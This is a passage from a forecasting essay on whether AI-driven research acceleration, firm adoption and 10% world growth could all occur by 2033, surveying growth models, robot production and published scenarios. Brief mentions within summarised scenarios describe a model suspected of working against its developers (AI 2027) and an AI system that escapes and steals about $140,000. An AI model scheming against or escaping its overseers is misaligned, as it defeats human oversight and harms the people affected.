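Most of the missing numbers exist inside AI companies or would be cheap for them to collect. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of requests, and these would do most to narrow the calculation:

| Missing figure | What it would determine | How companies could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency since 2024 | The return to research, and so the 15% threshold | Publish the computing power used to train each new model |
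| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How much AI labour contributes to total research effort | Publish the three shares over time |
| The research gain from a more capable model | The gain per ECI point, now put at 9% | Run a randomised trial that compares successive models |
| How well extra researchers can replace experiments | Whether a shortage of chips would stall the loop | Give teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or survey managers |
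| Software gains in small and large training runs | Whether the 6.5 holds when chips are fixed | Measure efficiency at several scales |

A trial comparing successive models would help most, because the gain per point is the least reliable number in the calculation. It would also avoid the problem that ended METR's earlier design, since researchers who refuse to work without AI might still accept last quarter's model for some tasks.

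The survey of managers would be the cheapest. Managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would probably also help less than expected.

Companies have little obligation to provide any of this. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which indicators to report. OpenAI supports mandatory reporting and has published the most detail, while Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from its own investigation.

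Cunningham and colleagues reported in September that they had found almost no data on what companies spend running AI for research. OpenAI's November update gave a first figure, reporting that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. That comes to about $600,000 over a working year, although the cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. If OpenAI also published what it spends on salaries and experiments, outsiders could estimate how much of its research effort AI already supplies.

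## Getting from the laboratory to the whole economy

Even a feedback loop strong enough to satisfy part A of the test question might barely change world output. Part C requires world output to grow 10% in a year, about seven percentage points more than usual. For that to happen, AI would have to do a very large share of ordinary work, and firms around the world would have to adopt it within a few years of the acceleration in research.

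### Narrow and broad capabilities

The narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms are enough to make software progress accelerate. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the broad capabilities that raise economic output also accelerate, but only if better software keeps improving them nearly as much as before.

Suppose the feedback loops in AI research have a combined strength of 1.2, meaning each 1% gain in software efficiency raises the speed of improvement by 1.2%. Software progress accelerates because the strength is above 1. But suppose each 1% gain also shrinks the benefit of better software for ordinary work by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows while software progress speeds up. If the benefit shrank by only 0.1%, the total would be 1.1 and both would accelerate.

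A shortage of data on work that a computer can't easily check, such as a manager's handling of a dispute, might shrink the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it more likely that narrow capabilities will accelerate first, with AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials while progress in messier fields stays slow. But they also suggest that narrow progress could become broad. A system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job, which would be useful almost everywhere.

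There is little direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to GDP. On average, the executives in the survey mentioned earlier expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Executives decide how fast their firms adopt AI, even though they may be poor judges of its progress.

### How slow tasks limit the whole

Broad capabilities also raise output less if some of the work is left for people and stays slow. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours' worth of it 100 times faster. The AI's share then takes 0.8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the job goes 4.8 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise that only to 5.0. If the AI instead did 95% of the work at the original speed, the job would go about 17 times as fast, and with 99%, about 50 times.

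Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks weak links. In their model every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit output. An elasticity, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

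Software is about 2% of US GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by only 2%. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinite productivity in all such work would raise GDP by about 19% (their draft gives 18%).

This is even less than the simple arithmetic implies:

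| Share of the work affected | Output if AI does it 100 times faster and people move to the rest | Output if it becomes infinitely productive and nobody moves (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 7.2 times |

Much of the difference arises because workers in the simple arithmetic use the time saved on one task to do their other tasks, whereas freed workers in Jones and Tonetti's calculation contribute nothing. If all the office workers moved to the remaining labour tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the formula would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. Many would need years of retraining, so the gain over a short period is probably nearer 19%.

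The result also depends heavily on σ. Automating that third of GDP raises output by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which machines do most of the thinking.

But these are one-off gains, and part C depends on how quickly they arrive. If a 19% gain arrived over two years, on top of ordinary 3% growth, output would grow by about 12% a year and part C would resolve yes. If the same gain were spread over ten years, growth would be less than 5% a year. Weak links alone therefore don't rule out a yes by 2033, but they mean AI would have to become extraordinarily productive at all office work, and reach most of the world's offices, within about two years.

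### Why growth models disagree

Estimates from published growth models of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the models rest on different assumptions about AI itself.

At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving per task. According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Even if AI halved the cost of each, productivity would rise by only 2.3% in total. Jones and Tonetti put his result at less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. They add that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points.

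*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. His inputs are also out of date. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, whereas high ones assume artificial general intelligence. Acemoglu's method gives a reasonable estimate of what an AI of fixed ability would add, but it can't show what would happen if the 4.6% became 50%.

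In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads as machines become able to do more tasks more cheaply than people. The extra output funds more research, which improves the machines, so growth accelerates. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have across American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other simulation, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than workers.

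*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from May, gives newer figures for the faster simulation. Income per person grows by about 7% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. If we interpolate between those dates and add population growth of just under 1%, total output would be growing by 10% a year around 2034, just too late for part C. But the simulation describes the United States, and it starts with growth of nearly 5%, more than twice the actual rate, so the real economy is already well behind it.

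The 3.6 points are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks American firms had automated, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. Even 9.5 points a year may be too slow for AI, though. At that rate, machines would take more than seven years to double their productivity relative to workers, while the efficiency of AI models has lately risen about 2.5-fold a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 for a similar reason, that automation could come earlier than Jones considers.

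The history of computing since 1970 supports Jones's caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that computing power became 100 million times cheaper, yet American incomes kept growing by 2% a year. Hardly anyone in 1970 would have predicted that if they had known how far the price would fall. But those computers couldn't do the weak-link tasks. Jones's example is that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI might be able to decide that too, so computers may be a poor precedent.

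At the high end, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model in which AI automates tasks in order of the computing power they require. Investment in chips and research raises effective computing power, which increases both the number of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available for each. Output rises, and a planner who foresees these gains decides how much of that output to reinvest.

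Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls this extremely unlikely, and Epoch says the model's predictions are not its own forecasts. The defaults leave out investors' doubts about whether automation will succeed, the difficulty of moving workers between tasks, and developers' inability to capture the full value of their research. Epoch offers each as an optional setting. The economist Ben Golub, in a review for Epoch AI, found some of the model's assumptions controversial, including those about the cost of expanding production quickly.

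| Model | Result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth | AI can profitably do only about 5% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower simulation | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Machines gain on workers by 3.6 points a year |
| Jones, faster simulation | 13% growth by 2040 | Machines gain on workers by 9.5 points a year |
| *GATE*, default settings | 23% growth in 2027 | Enough computing power automates every task, and investors know it |

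*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links, but these can't fully explain it, because Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports dramatic gains over about a decade from a model with similar bottlenecks. The larger difference is how soon AI takes over the last tasks. In GATE this happens quickly because the model assumes that AI without a body can replace people at everything, including plumbing and surgery. Epoch concedes that in practice AI would need robots, so GATE is most plausible for office work, and its growth rates for the whole economy are much too high for the next few years.

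### What firms are doing with AI

Earlier technologies took decades to change the economy. Jones says electricity and computers each took about 50 years. He notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

AI is spreading faster than that, at least by the measure in part B. The share of US firms that report using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census Bureau data in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 50% in early 2031. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, which rises fastest in the middle. If AI does too, and every firm eventually uses it, the share will pass 50% around the end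 of 2029.

Part B can still be met if adoption slows. From the summer of 2026, adoption needs to rise by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points a month to reach half of firms by the end of 2033. The main risk is that too few firms will ever have a use for AI. If 60% eventually do, the S-curve reaches 50% in 2031, but if the ceiling is 45%, it never does. Two readings eight months apart aren't enough to estimate the ceiling.

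McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Firms may need time to reorganise before profits rise, or competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers. If they pass on the savings, GDP could grow without profits growing, so the unchanged share is only weak evidence against an effect on output.

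Software offers a better test, since AI is strongest there. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The bottleneck arithmetic gives the same result if coding is a little over a third of the work behind a release, because making that share 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by about 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, which is more worrying for anyone expecting rapid growth. Users may not have wanted much more software, or the extra releases may not have been very good.

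AI companies' revenue is the strongest evidence on the other side. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion and had more than tripled since 2025 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annual run rate had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). If both figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output.

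Epoch AI's *AI 2030* estimates that AI laboratories' revenue has recently tripled every year. At that rate, the $135 billion would become about $11 trillion in 2030 and $33 trillion in 2031, about as much as the US economy produces today. The yearly increase in revenue would first exceed a tenth of world output in 2031. Even then, part C might not resolve yes, because some of that revenue would replace spending on other things.

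Five more triplings of revenue would be extraordinary, but one or two would not be. Revenue is a good early signal because customers have to find AI worth paying for. If revenue growth slowed to doubling each year, the two companies would take in about $4 trillion in 2031 and $17 trillion in 2033. Their revenue would rise by about $9 trillion in the final year, well short of a tenth of world output.

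### Power, chips and robots

*AI 2030* forecasts that the largest training runs will need gigawatts of electricity, close to the average demand of a large city. Replacing workers across the economy would take much more. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of one office worker. A chip can run nonstop, so about 250 million of them could match the hours of a billion people. If each drew 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would use about a tenth of the world's electricity.

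That is a lot to add by 2033, but more efficient AI would need less electricity. If efficiency doubled twice, the same work would take less than 3% of today's supply. A shortage of electricity therefore seems more likely to delay the automation of office work than to prevent it. Local opposition could lengthen the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years.

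Physical work is harder to automate because someone has to build the robots. 80,000 Hours says that without robots, the intelligence explosion would fizzle out once extra thinking stopped being useful. If everyone already had a hundred experts checking each small decision, another expert would add almost nothing.

With robots, the economy could enter what Forethought calls an industrial explosion. Today a country can invest its income in more factories but not in more workers, so each new factory adds less than the last. If factories can make robots that do everything a worker does, doubling the robots, tools and factories should roughly double output, and part of that output can pay for the next doubling. This loop produces the 30% growth in Epoch AI's robot model. If the robots also do research, each generation of robots is more productive than the last, and growth accelerates.

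80,000 Hours reports that Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do, and that the energy limit is very distant. Five percent of the available solar energy could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. The time needed to build a complete set of solar panels, chip plants and robots limits how fast the economy can grow. Nobody knows how short that time could be, though a fruit fly builds a brain and a working body in about a week.

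A forecast to 2033 depends far more on how many useful robots exist by then than on these distant limits. About 3.6 billion people work, and labour earns roughly two thirds of income, so to add seven percentage points to world growth in a year, robots would have to contribute about 10% more labour, or the work of some 370 million people. A robot that ran day and night might do the work of four people, so the world would need about 90 million new robots that year.

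According to 80,000 Hours, car factories might be able to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year if they stopped making cars. American car plants set a precedent for fast conversion when they switched to military aircraft soon after the Second World War began, but they were building aircraft that already worked. Nobody yet sells a robot that can do most manual jobs, and on the generous timetable the AI that might design one arrives in mid-2031. That would leave about two years to perfect the robot, convert the factories and get the machines into use. I think an industrial explosion could plausibly follow an intelligence explosion, but probably after 2033.

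### Whether AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think even office work will change slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Methods can improve as fast as researchers work, but adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws change.

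Factory owners gained little from electricity when they just replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The gains came after they rearranged their factories around many small motors, which took about forty years because managers had to learn a new way of working. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot may likewise gain little until it redesigns their work.

The usual reply is that AI workers could fill existing jobs as they are, and that a new firm could skip the redesign by starting with AI workers and taking customers from slower rivals. This is convincing for translation or bookkeeping, but less so for medicine, where a new firm needs the same licences as an old one. A regulator may also want years of results from real patients, and more intelligence wouldn't shorten that wait.

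Slow adoption in some sectors doesn't have to prevent rapid growth overall. If a fifth of the economy adopted AI at once and grew by 42% a year while the rest grew by 2%, total growth would be 10%. But weak links make that hard to sustain, because prices fall in a sector that becomes much more productive, so its share of the economy tends to shrink. Jones's slides show computing's share of American output staying at only a few percent, even though computers are everywhere.

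Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong against part C by 2033, and the profit figures are consistent with it, but it is weak against part B because firms can report using AI long before they redesign anything. The argument also depends on AI remaining a tool that organisations fit into their existing work. If AI could run a whole organisation, the history of electric motors would be a much weaker guide.

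### Whether research or ordinary work comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, disagree both with Narayanan and Kapoor and with people who expect a sudden explosion. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they accept that AI could make the economy grow explosively, but they expect more of the gains to come from AI doing ordinary jobs than from AI doing research.

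One of their reasons is that research accounts for only part of economic growth. Output also rises when workers get more and better equipment, and when AI adds to the workforce. Another reason is that research is harder to automate than it looks. Scientists reason about problems, but they also run equipment, manage projects and persuade colleagues. An AI that could do all this could probably do most other jobs too, and companies would have sold earlier versions to banks and retailers long before it could replace a whole research team.

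AI research may be the exception, because its results are easier to check and AI companies can automate their own work without anyone's permission. The evidence so far supports this. Anthropic's models lead about a quarter of its research and development, while nine in ten executives elsewhere report no effect from AI. Erdil and Barnett could answer that the tasks AI still fails at inside the laboratories, such as judging what is worth studying, require broad ability. METR's finding that AI-designed tests were useless supports that answer.

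Even if they are right that selling AI to the rest of the economy will bring in far more money than using it for research, research may still accelerate first. For the test question, the order matters more than the revenue. If broad automation comes first, part A is unlikely to resolve yes while the economy still looks normal, and growth should be rising noticeably before the end of the decade. If research comes first, part A could resolve yes in 2031 with world growth still near 3%, leaving two years for everything else. The present gap between AI companies and other firms makes it more likely that research will come first, so even a clear yes on part A should raise the probability of part C only moderately.

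## Writing the scenario year by year, 2027 to 2033

Two years is very little time for faster AI research to reach the whole world economy. One way to judge whether it could be enough is to write a dated scenario that describes, with numbers, what happens each year until the deadline. A forecaster who says only that AI research accelerates and growth follows can forget that robot factories have to be built. Describing the spring of 2032 requires the forecaster to say whether those factories are running yet.

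### What a scenario can and can't show

Dates mainly help a forecaster find missing steps and inconsistent numbers. For example, *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios. In the fastest, Take-off, China and the United States open their first large robot factories at the end of 2029, and world economic growth reaches double digits around 2031. The factories can make tens of thousands of human-sized robots a month. At 50,000 a month, they would make 600,000 a year. But if robots had to supply all the extra growth, the world would need about 90 million new ones in one year, or 150 times as many. Production would have to double about every three months for nearly two years. Automated office work could supply much of the growth instead, making the dates easier to meet, but the scenario doesn't specify the split.

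Giving numbers also lets other people catch mistakes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. One reader noticed a footnote in which world output grows "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The same footnote has the average person's wealth rising 200-fold, so output was presumably meant to grow 200-fold too. That is about 70% growth a year, which is consistent with the scenario's limit of one doubling of the economy per year. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that limit in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario.

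Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because everything in it has to happen, but often makes it feel more likely. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations within the year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though every case that fits the second question also fits the first. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break.

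A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If a scenario has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole has a 35% chance. At 80% per step, it has an 11% chance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It assigns events to particular months, including a theft of the company's software by Chinese spies and a vote by its oversight committee, so it never had any real chance of coming true exactly as written.

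That doesn't make its main outcome improbable, since AI could take over AI research by many other routes and on other dates. The authors gave 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later, and they have revised them since. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything within one year. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Even if it started in 2027 and took five years, it would finish before the end of 2033.

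The probability of one detailed path to an outcome is only a lower bound on the probability of that outcome. A forecaster who has just spent a week writing such a path will probably find it hard to believe how low that bound is.

### How to write one

The scenario starts from the latest value of each quantity in the test question. In December 2026, the ECI is rising by about 16 points a year and world output by about 3%. About a quarter of US firms use AI, if the share has kept rising by half a point a month since the summer. Computing power is harder to establish. In 2025, *AI 2027* projected that AI worldwide would draw up to 38 gigawatts in 2026, 33 of them in the United States. A measured figure would be better, if one is available.

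The forecaster then writes the scenario one short period at a time, asking only what would happen next. The AI Futures Project wrote its scenario this way, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to the end. The team then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Three months is a sensible period for research, because a new generation of models can take about that long. For power stations and economic statistics, yearly periods are enough.

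The Centre for Future Generations used a grid instead. One axis is the speed of AI progress, and the other is whether a single organisation or many develop the most advanced systems. It placed five scenarios on the grid and refined them with structured feedback from outside experts. A grid makes it harder to overlook a whole class of outcomes, but it can lead a writer to invent a path just to fill an empty corner. A writer who works forward period by period can produce one coherent story and neglect other outcomes. For the test question, a forecaster can combine the methods by writing one path forward and then asking where it would turn into each of the other three outcomes.

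The forecaster then needs to check each period against computing power, money, electricity and institutions. Checking computing power often lowers a claimed speedup. In the June 2027 section of *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times as fast, because about half of normal progress comes from computing power, which is still growing at its usual speed. By the same calculation, software would have to improve five times as fast for overall progress to triple, as part A of the test question requires.

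In the scenario, OpenBrain's six gigawatts of computing equipment is worth $200 billion and the world's 38 gigawatts is worth $1 trillion, or $26 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt. Adding 25 gigawatts in a year would therefore cost $650 billion to $830 billion. Investors may provide much more than that. Wachter and Wachter cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Two trillion dollars would buy at least 60 gigawatts, more than the world's AI used in 2026 on the scenario's figures, so supplying the electricity might be harder than raising the money.

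A writer can use *GATE* to check several of these quantities together. They can replace its default settings with slower ones and see whether a given growth path needs more investment than the economy could plausibly provide.

Institutions are the easiest part of a scenario to forget because they aren't measured in numbers. A step such as "the two governments reach an agreement" needs someone to sign the agreement and a reason for them to sign. One reader objected that *AI 2040* assumes American leaders in 2028 will see AI as inseparable from competition with China, when a politician may well see two unrelated issues. The reader also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given that it has the legal means and voters dislike the companies. These objections don't prove the scenario wrong, but they identify decisions that readers might otherwise have accepted without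 noticing.

When a step could easily go either way and much depends on it, the writer should continue the scenario from each outcome. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers suspect in October 2027 that their best model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and slows down in the other.

### What the published scenarios assume

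Published scenarios differ as much over who gets to use the most capable AI as over when it arrives. The table includes a June 2025 online reply to *AI 2027* by three writers, in which superintelligence never arrives.

| Scenario | Main dates | What drives events | Who uses the AI | Where the path divides | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence in December 2027 | One company automates its own research | The company keeps its best models and sells a cheaper one | October 2027, over a suspect model | 2027 most likely, medians later |
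| *AI 2040* | Superintelligence in 2040, or 2030 without a deal | The US and China restrict AI research | Many companies and countries catch up | A presidential decision in 2028 or 2029 | A recommendation, with a 5–20% chance |
| Centre for Future Generations, Take-off | Superintelligent AI on sale by early 2029 | American and Chinese companies automate research | Almost everyone, partly through free downloads | 2030, over whether AI still serves people | Plausible, with no probability |
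| Centre for Future Generations, other four | Endings from 2028 to 2032 | Technical limits, market power, diplomacy or an arms race | From everyone to secret military projects | 2027 to 2029 | Plausible, with no probability |
| Online reply to *AI 2027* | From 2025, with no superintelligence | AI matches very able people, then lacks computing power to go further | Firms and the general public | When AI stops short of superintelligence | Effects at least this large "nearly certain" within 5–10 years |

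*AI 2027* puts the acceleration inside one company. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about fifty times human thinking speed, and its algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as they would without AI. The public has only a small version of an earlier model, released in July. That version is better than a typical OpenBrain employee, and startups are promising to use AI to disrupt almost every white-collar profession. Part A of the test question would clearly be on course for a yes, but the rest of the economy would have barely begun to react.

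The Centre for Future Generations' scenario Take-off begins in much the same way. The leading American company withholds its best model in 2027 and improves it for internal use. But in 2028, the President worries about the company's growing power and asks it to release the model. In return, the government removes legal obstacles to using the model and offers the company contracts. Two months after the release, a Chinese rival publishes models that anyone can download, to keep American companies from controlling the market. Firms that adopt these systems overtake those that don't.

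This explains why the best systems would be released outside the laboratory, which any forecast of broad deployment has to explain. The explanation is fairly convincing, since fear of a rival's dominance has often led companies to give software away. But a government with the same fear could easily decide to keep the best model for itself, as both governments do in the Centre's Arms race scenario.

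In the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, the same events lead to two different endings. An AI system escapes and steals about $140,000, and the United States and China restrict the release of more capable models. In one ending, a licensing system lets companies sell advanced AI again, most industries use it, and world growth reaches 7% in 2032, three percentage points short of part C. In the other, AI can do research as well as specialist scientists by mid-2031, but governments permit it only in sealed data centres for approved projects, so the acceleration is confined to laboratories.

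In the *AI 2040* scenario, the question could resolve no during the fastest economic boom in history. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list, not a prediction, and Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance. The agreement in the scenario bans runaway intelligence explosions, but the economy still grows by about 85% in 2032–33 because AI of roughly expert ability spreads widely and robots multiply. Parts B and C would resolve yes by a very wide margin. Part A might resolve no because the governments would be holding AI progress to a steadier pace, and the whole question would then resolve no. This is another reason to record the three parts separately.

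The opposite can happen too. In another online scenario, which runs to 2040, AI does AI research at unprecedented speed after about 2028, but the economy is growing by only about 5% in the early 2030s. The author argues that by then hardly anything depends on more intelligence, so people don't notice AI getting smarter. Kokotajlo disagreed and predicted much faster change. They disagree mainly about how much slow physical and human steps will hold AI back, which is also the main doubt about part C.

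### A worked path to yes

The following path satisfies all three parts of the test question. It illustrates how much has to go right, and roughly when, but it is not a forecast.

| Year | Speed of software progress (2024–26 = 1) | ECI points gained | US firms using AI at year end | AI power and chips | World growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, start | About 1 | 16 | 25% | 38 GW, 27 million | 3% |
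| 2027 | 2 | 19 | 31% | 52 GW, 37 million | 3% |
| 2028 | 2.5 | 23 | 38% | 70 GW, 50 million | 3.1% |
| 2029 | 3 | 26 | 45% | 95 GW, 68 million | 3.3% |
| 2030 | 4 | 34 | 52% | 125 GW, 89 million | 3.8% |
| 2031 | 6 | 49 | 60% | 160 GW, 114 million | 5% |
| 2032 | 5 | 41 | 68% | 200 GW, 143 million | 7% |
| 2033 | 4 | 34 | 75% | 250 GW, 179 million | 10.5% |

The chip counts assume that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The 2026 row combines measured figures with the estimates described earlier.

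In 2027 and 2028, little changes outside the AI companies. Their agents do most well-defined research tasks, while people still choose the projects. These years may look too slow compared with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, but that estimate included unreleased models, and in this scenario the best public models take longer to reach that pace.

During 2029, AI learns to judge which experiments are worth running, and by December the leading companies no longer need human researchers. In 2030, the share of US firms using AI passes half, which settles part B. Most of these firms still use AI as a tool that their staff operate, so world growth rises by only half a percentage point.

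In 2031, software improves six times as fast as it did in 2024–26, and the ECI rises by 49 points, enough for part A. The three judges might have to confirm this, because the index could well have stopped working by then. The companies release the new systems within months. The systems can take over an office job without any redesign of the work, so firms that already pay for AI can start using them quickly.

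Robots start to matter in 2032, when factories make about 2.5 million of them. Production rises to 13 million in 2033. World growth reaches 10.5% that year, so part C resolves yes, but only by half a percentage point.

### Checking the numbers

Some of these figures are less extreme than they look. At the prices in *AI 2027*, the 50 gigawatts added in 2033 would cost $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion, well within Amodei's prediction for 2029. The 250-gigawatt total would be about 7% of the world's current electricity production. If world supply grows by 3% a year, AI would use about two fifths of the increase in 2033. That would be possible but difficult, especially near the cities and cables where companies want to build.

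The revenue this path requires of AI companies is also plausible. By 2033, automated office work makes world output about 14% higher than it would otherwise be, a gain worth roughly $20 trillion a year. If AI companies charge a fifth of that, they take in about $4 trillion a year, thirty times the $135 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly take in now. Revenue would need to grow by about 60% a year, much less than its recent tripling.

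The electricity figures make part A harder to satisfy, however. Power grows by about a third a year in this path. Even if chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, total computing power less than doubles annually, whereas leading companies' stock of chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. Computing power therefore adds only about half as much to AI progress as it used to. Software has to improve five and a half times as fast to satisfy part A, instead of five, so the path uses six for 2031.

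The growth figures are the hardest part of the scenario to achieve. Of the 10.5% growth in 2033, three percentage points are ordinary growth, about six and a half come from office work, and one comes from robots. By 2033, the scenario has used about three quarters of the 19% that Jones and Tonetti's formula allows for American office work when displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. The scenario assumes this for the whole world, although people in poorer countries do much less of their work on computers. Growth of 10% would be easier to reach if robots arrived sooner. Thirteen million robots a year is only about an eighth of the lowest estimate of what converted car factories could make, but those factories would first need a robot design that works.

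Other scenarios show how unusual this growth would be. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World", in which AI assists workers, with an "Agent World", in which AI works independently. Annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World, and the median difference is 2.6 points. Even the average difference, added to ordinary growth of 3%, gives only about 7%. The extreme case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, has GDP 32% higher by 2030. If that gain is spread evenly over four years, AI adds about seven points a year, close to what this path reaches in 2033. But the paper places that case well beyond the usual estimates, which are closer to 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year.

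### Where the path could turn

Most of the doubt lies in three places.

In 2029, AI has to become able to choose its own research. Current models do this poorly, as METR's experiment with AI-designed tests showed. If people still have to make those choices in 2030, research may continue at two or three times its old speed, and part A fails. The result could still be wide use without acceleration if firms keep adopting useful but unspectacular AI. This happens in one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, where progress stalls and investors panic, but AI still becomes an everyday tool. The result would be neither wide use nor acceleration if disappointed investors stopped paying for chips and fewer than half of firms ever found a use for AI.

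In 2031, software progress has to become six times as fast while chips for experiments remain scarce. Tadepalli's figure for substitution implies a limit of three times as fast. Under that limit, the ECI would gain only about 26 points a year, far short of the 45 required. The result would be wide use of AI without acceleration, since more than half of firms already use it by then.

Even with enough experiments, there may not be enough software improvements left to find. At six times the normal speed, software quality would double sixteen times in 2031 if it normally doubles every four and a half months, or eight times if it normally doubles every nine. The AI Futures Project illustrates a very large speed-up with a case in which the cost of training a given model halves five to ten times and then levels off. A limit that close would make part A impossible in this path under the faster estimate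 of normal progress, but perhaps not under the slower one.

In late 2031, the companies have to release their new systems, and the rest of the world has to adopt them within two years. A government that feared terrorism or wanted a military advantage could stop the release. Hospitals, ministries and insurers might also need longer than two years to trust AI with whole jobs. The systems that caused part A to resolve yes would then stay mostly inside the laboratories, and part C would fail. Part B would still resolve yes, because its survey counts the older tools that firms already use.

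If every event in the scenario after 2026 happened one year later, world growth in 2033 would be 7%, and the test question would resolve no.

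## Working out what changes for work, science, security and government

If those events arrive on time, the resulting growth could come with soaring or collapsing wages, and it could make governments more capable or less accountable. These consequences don't affect how the test question resolves, but working through them helps a forecaster see which would be visible before the deadline and which might lead governments to stop the process first.

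### Wages in a race between automation and investment

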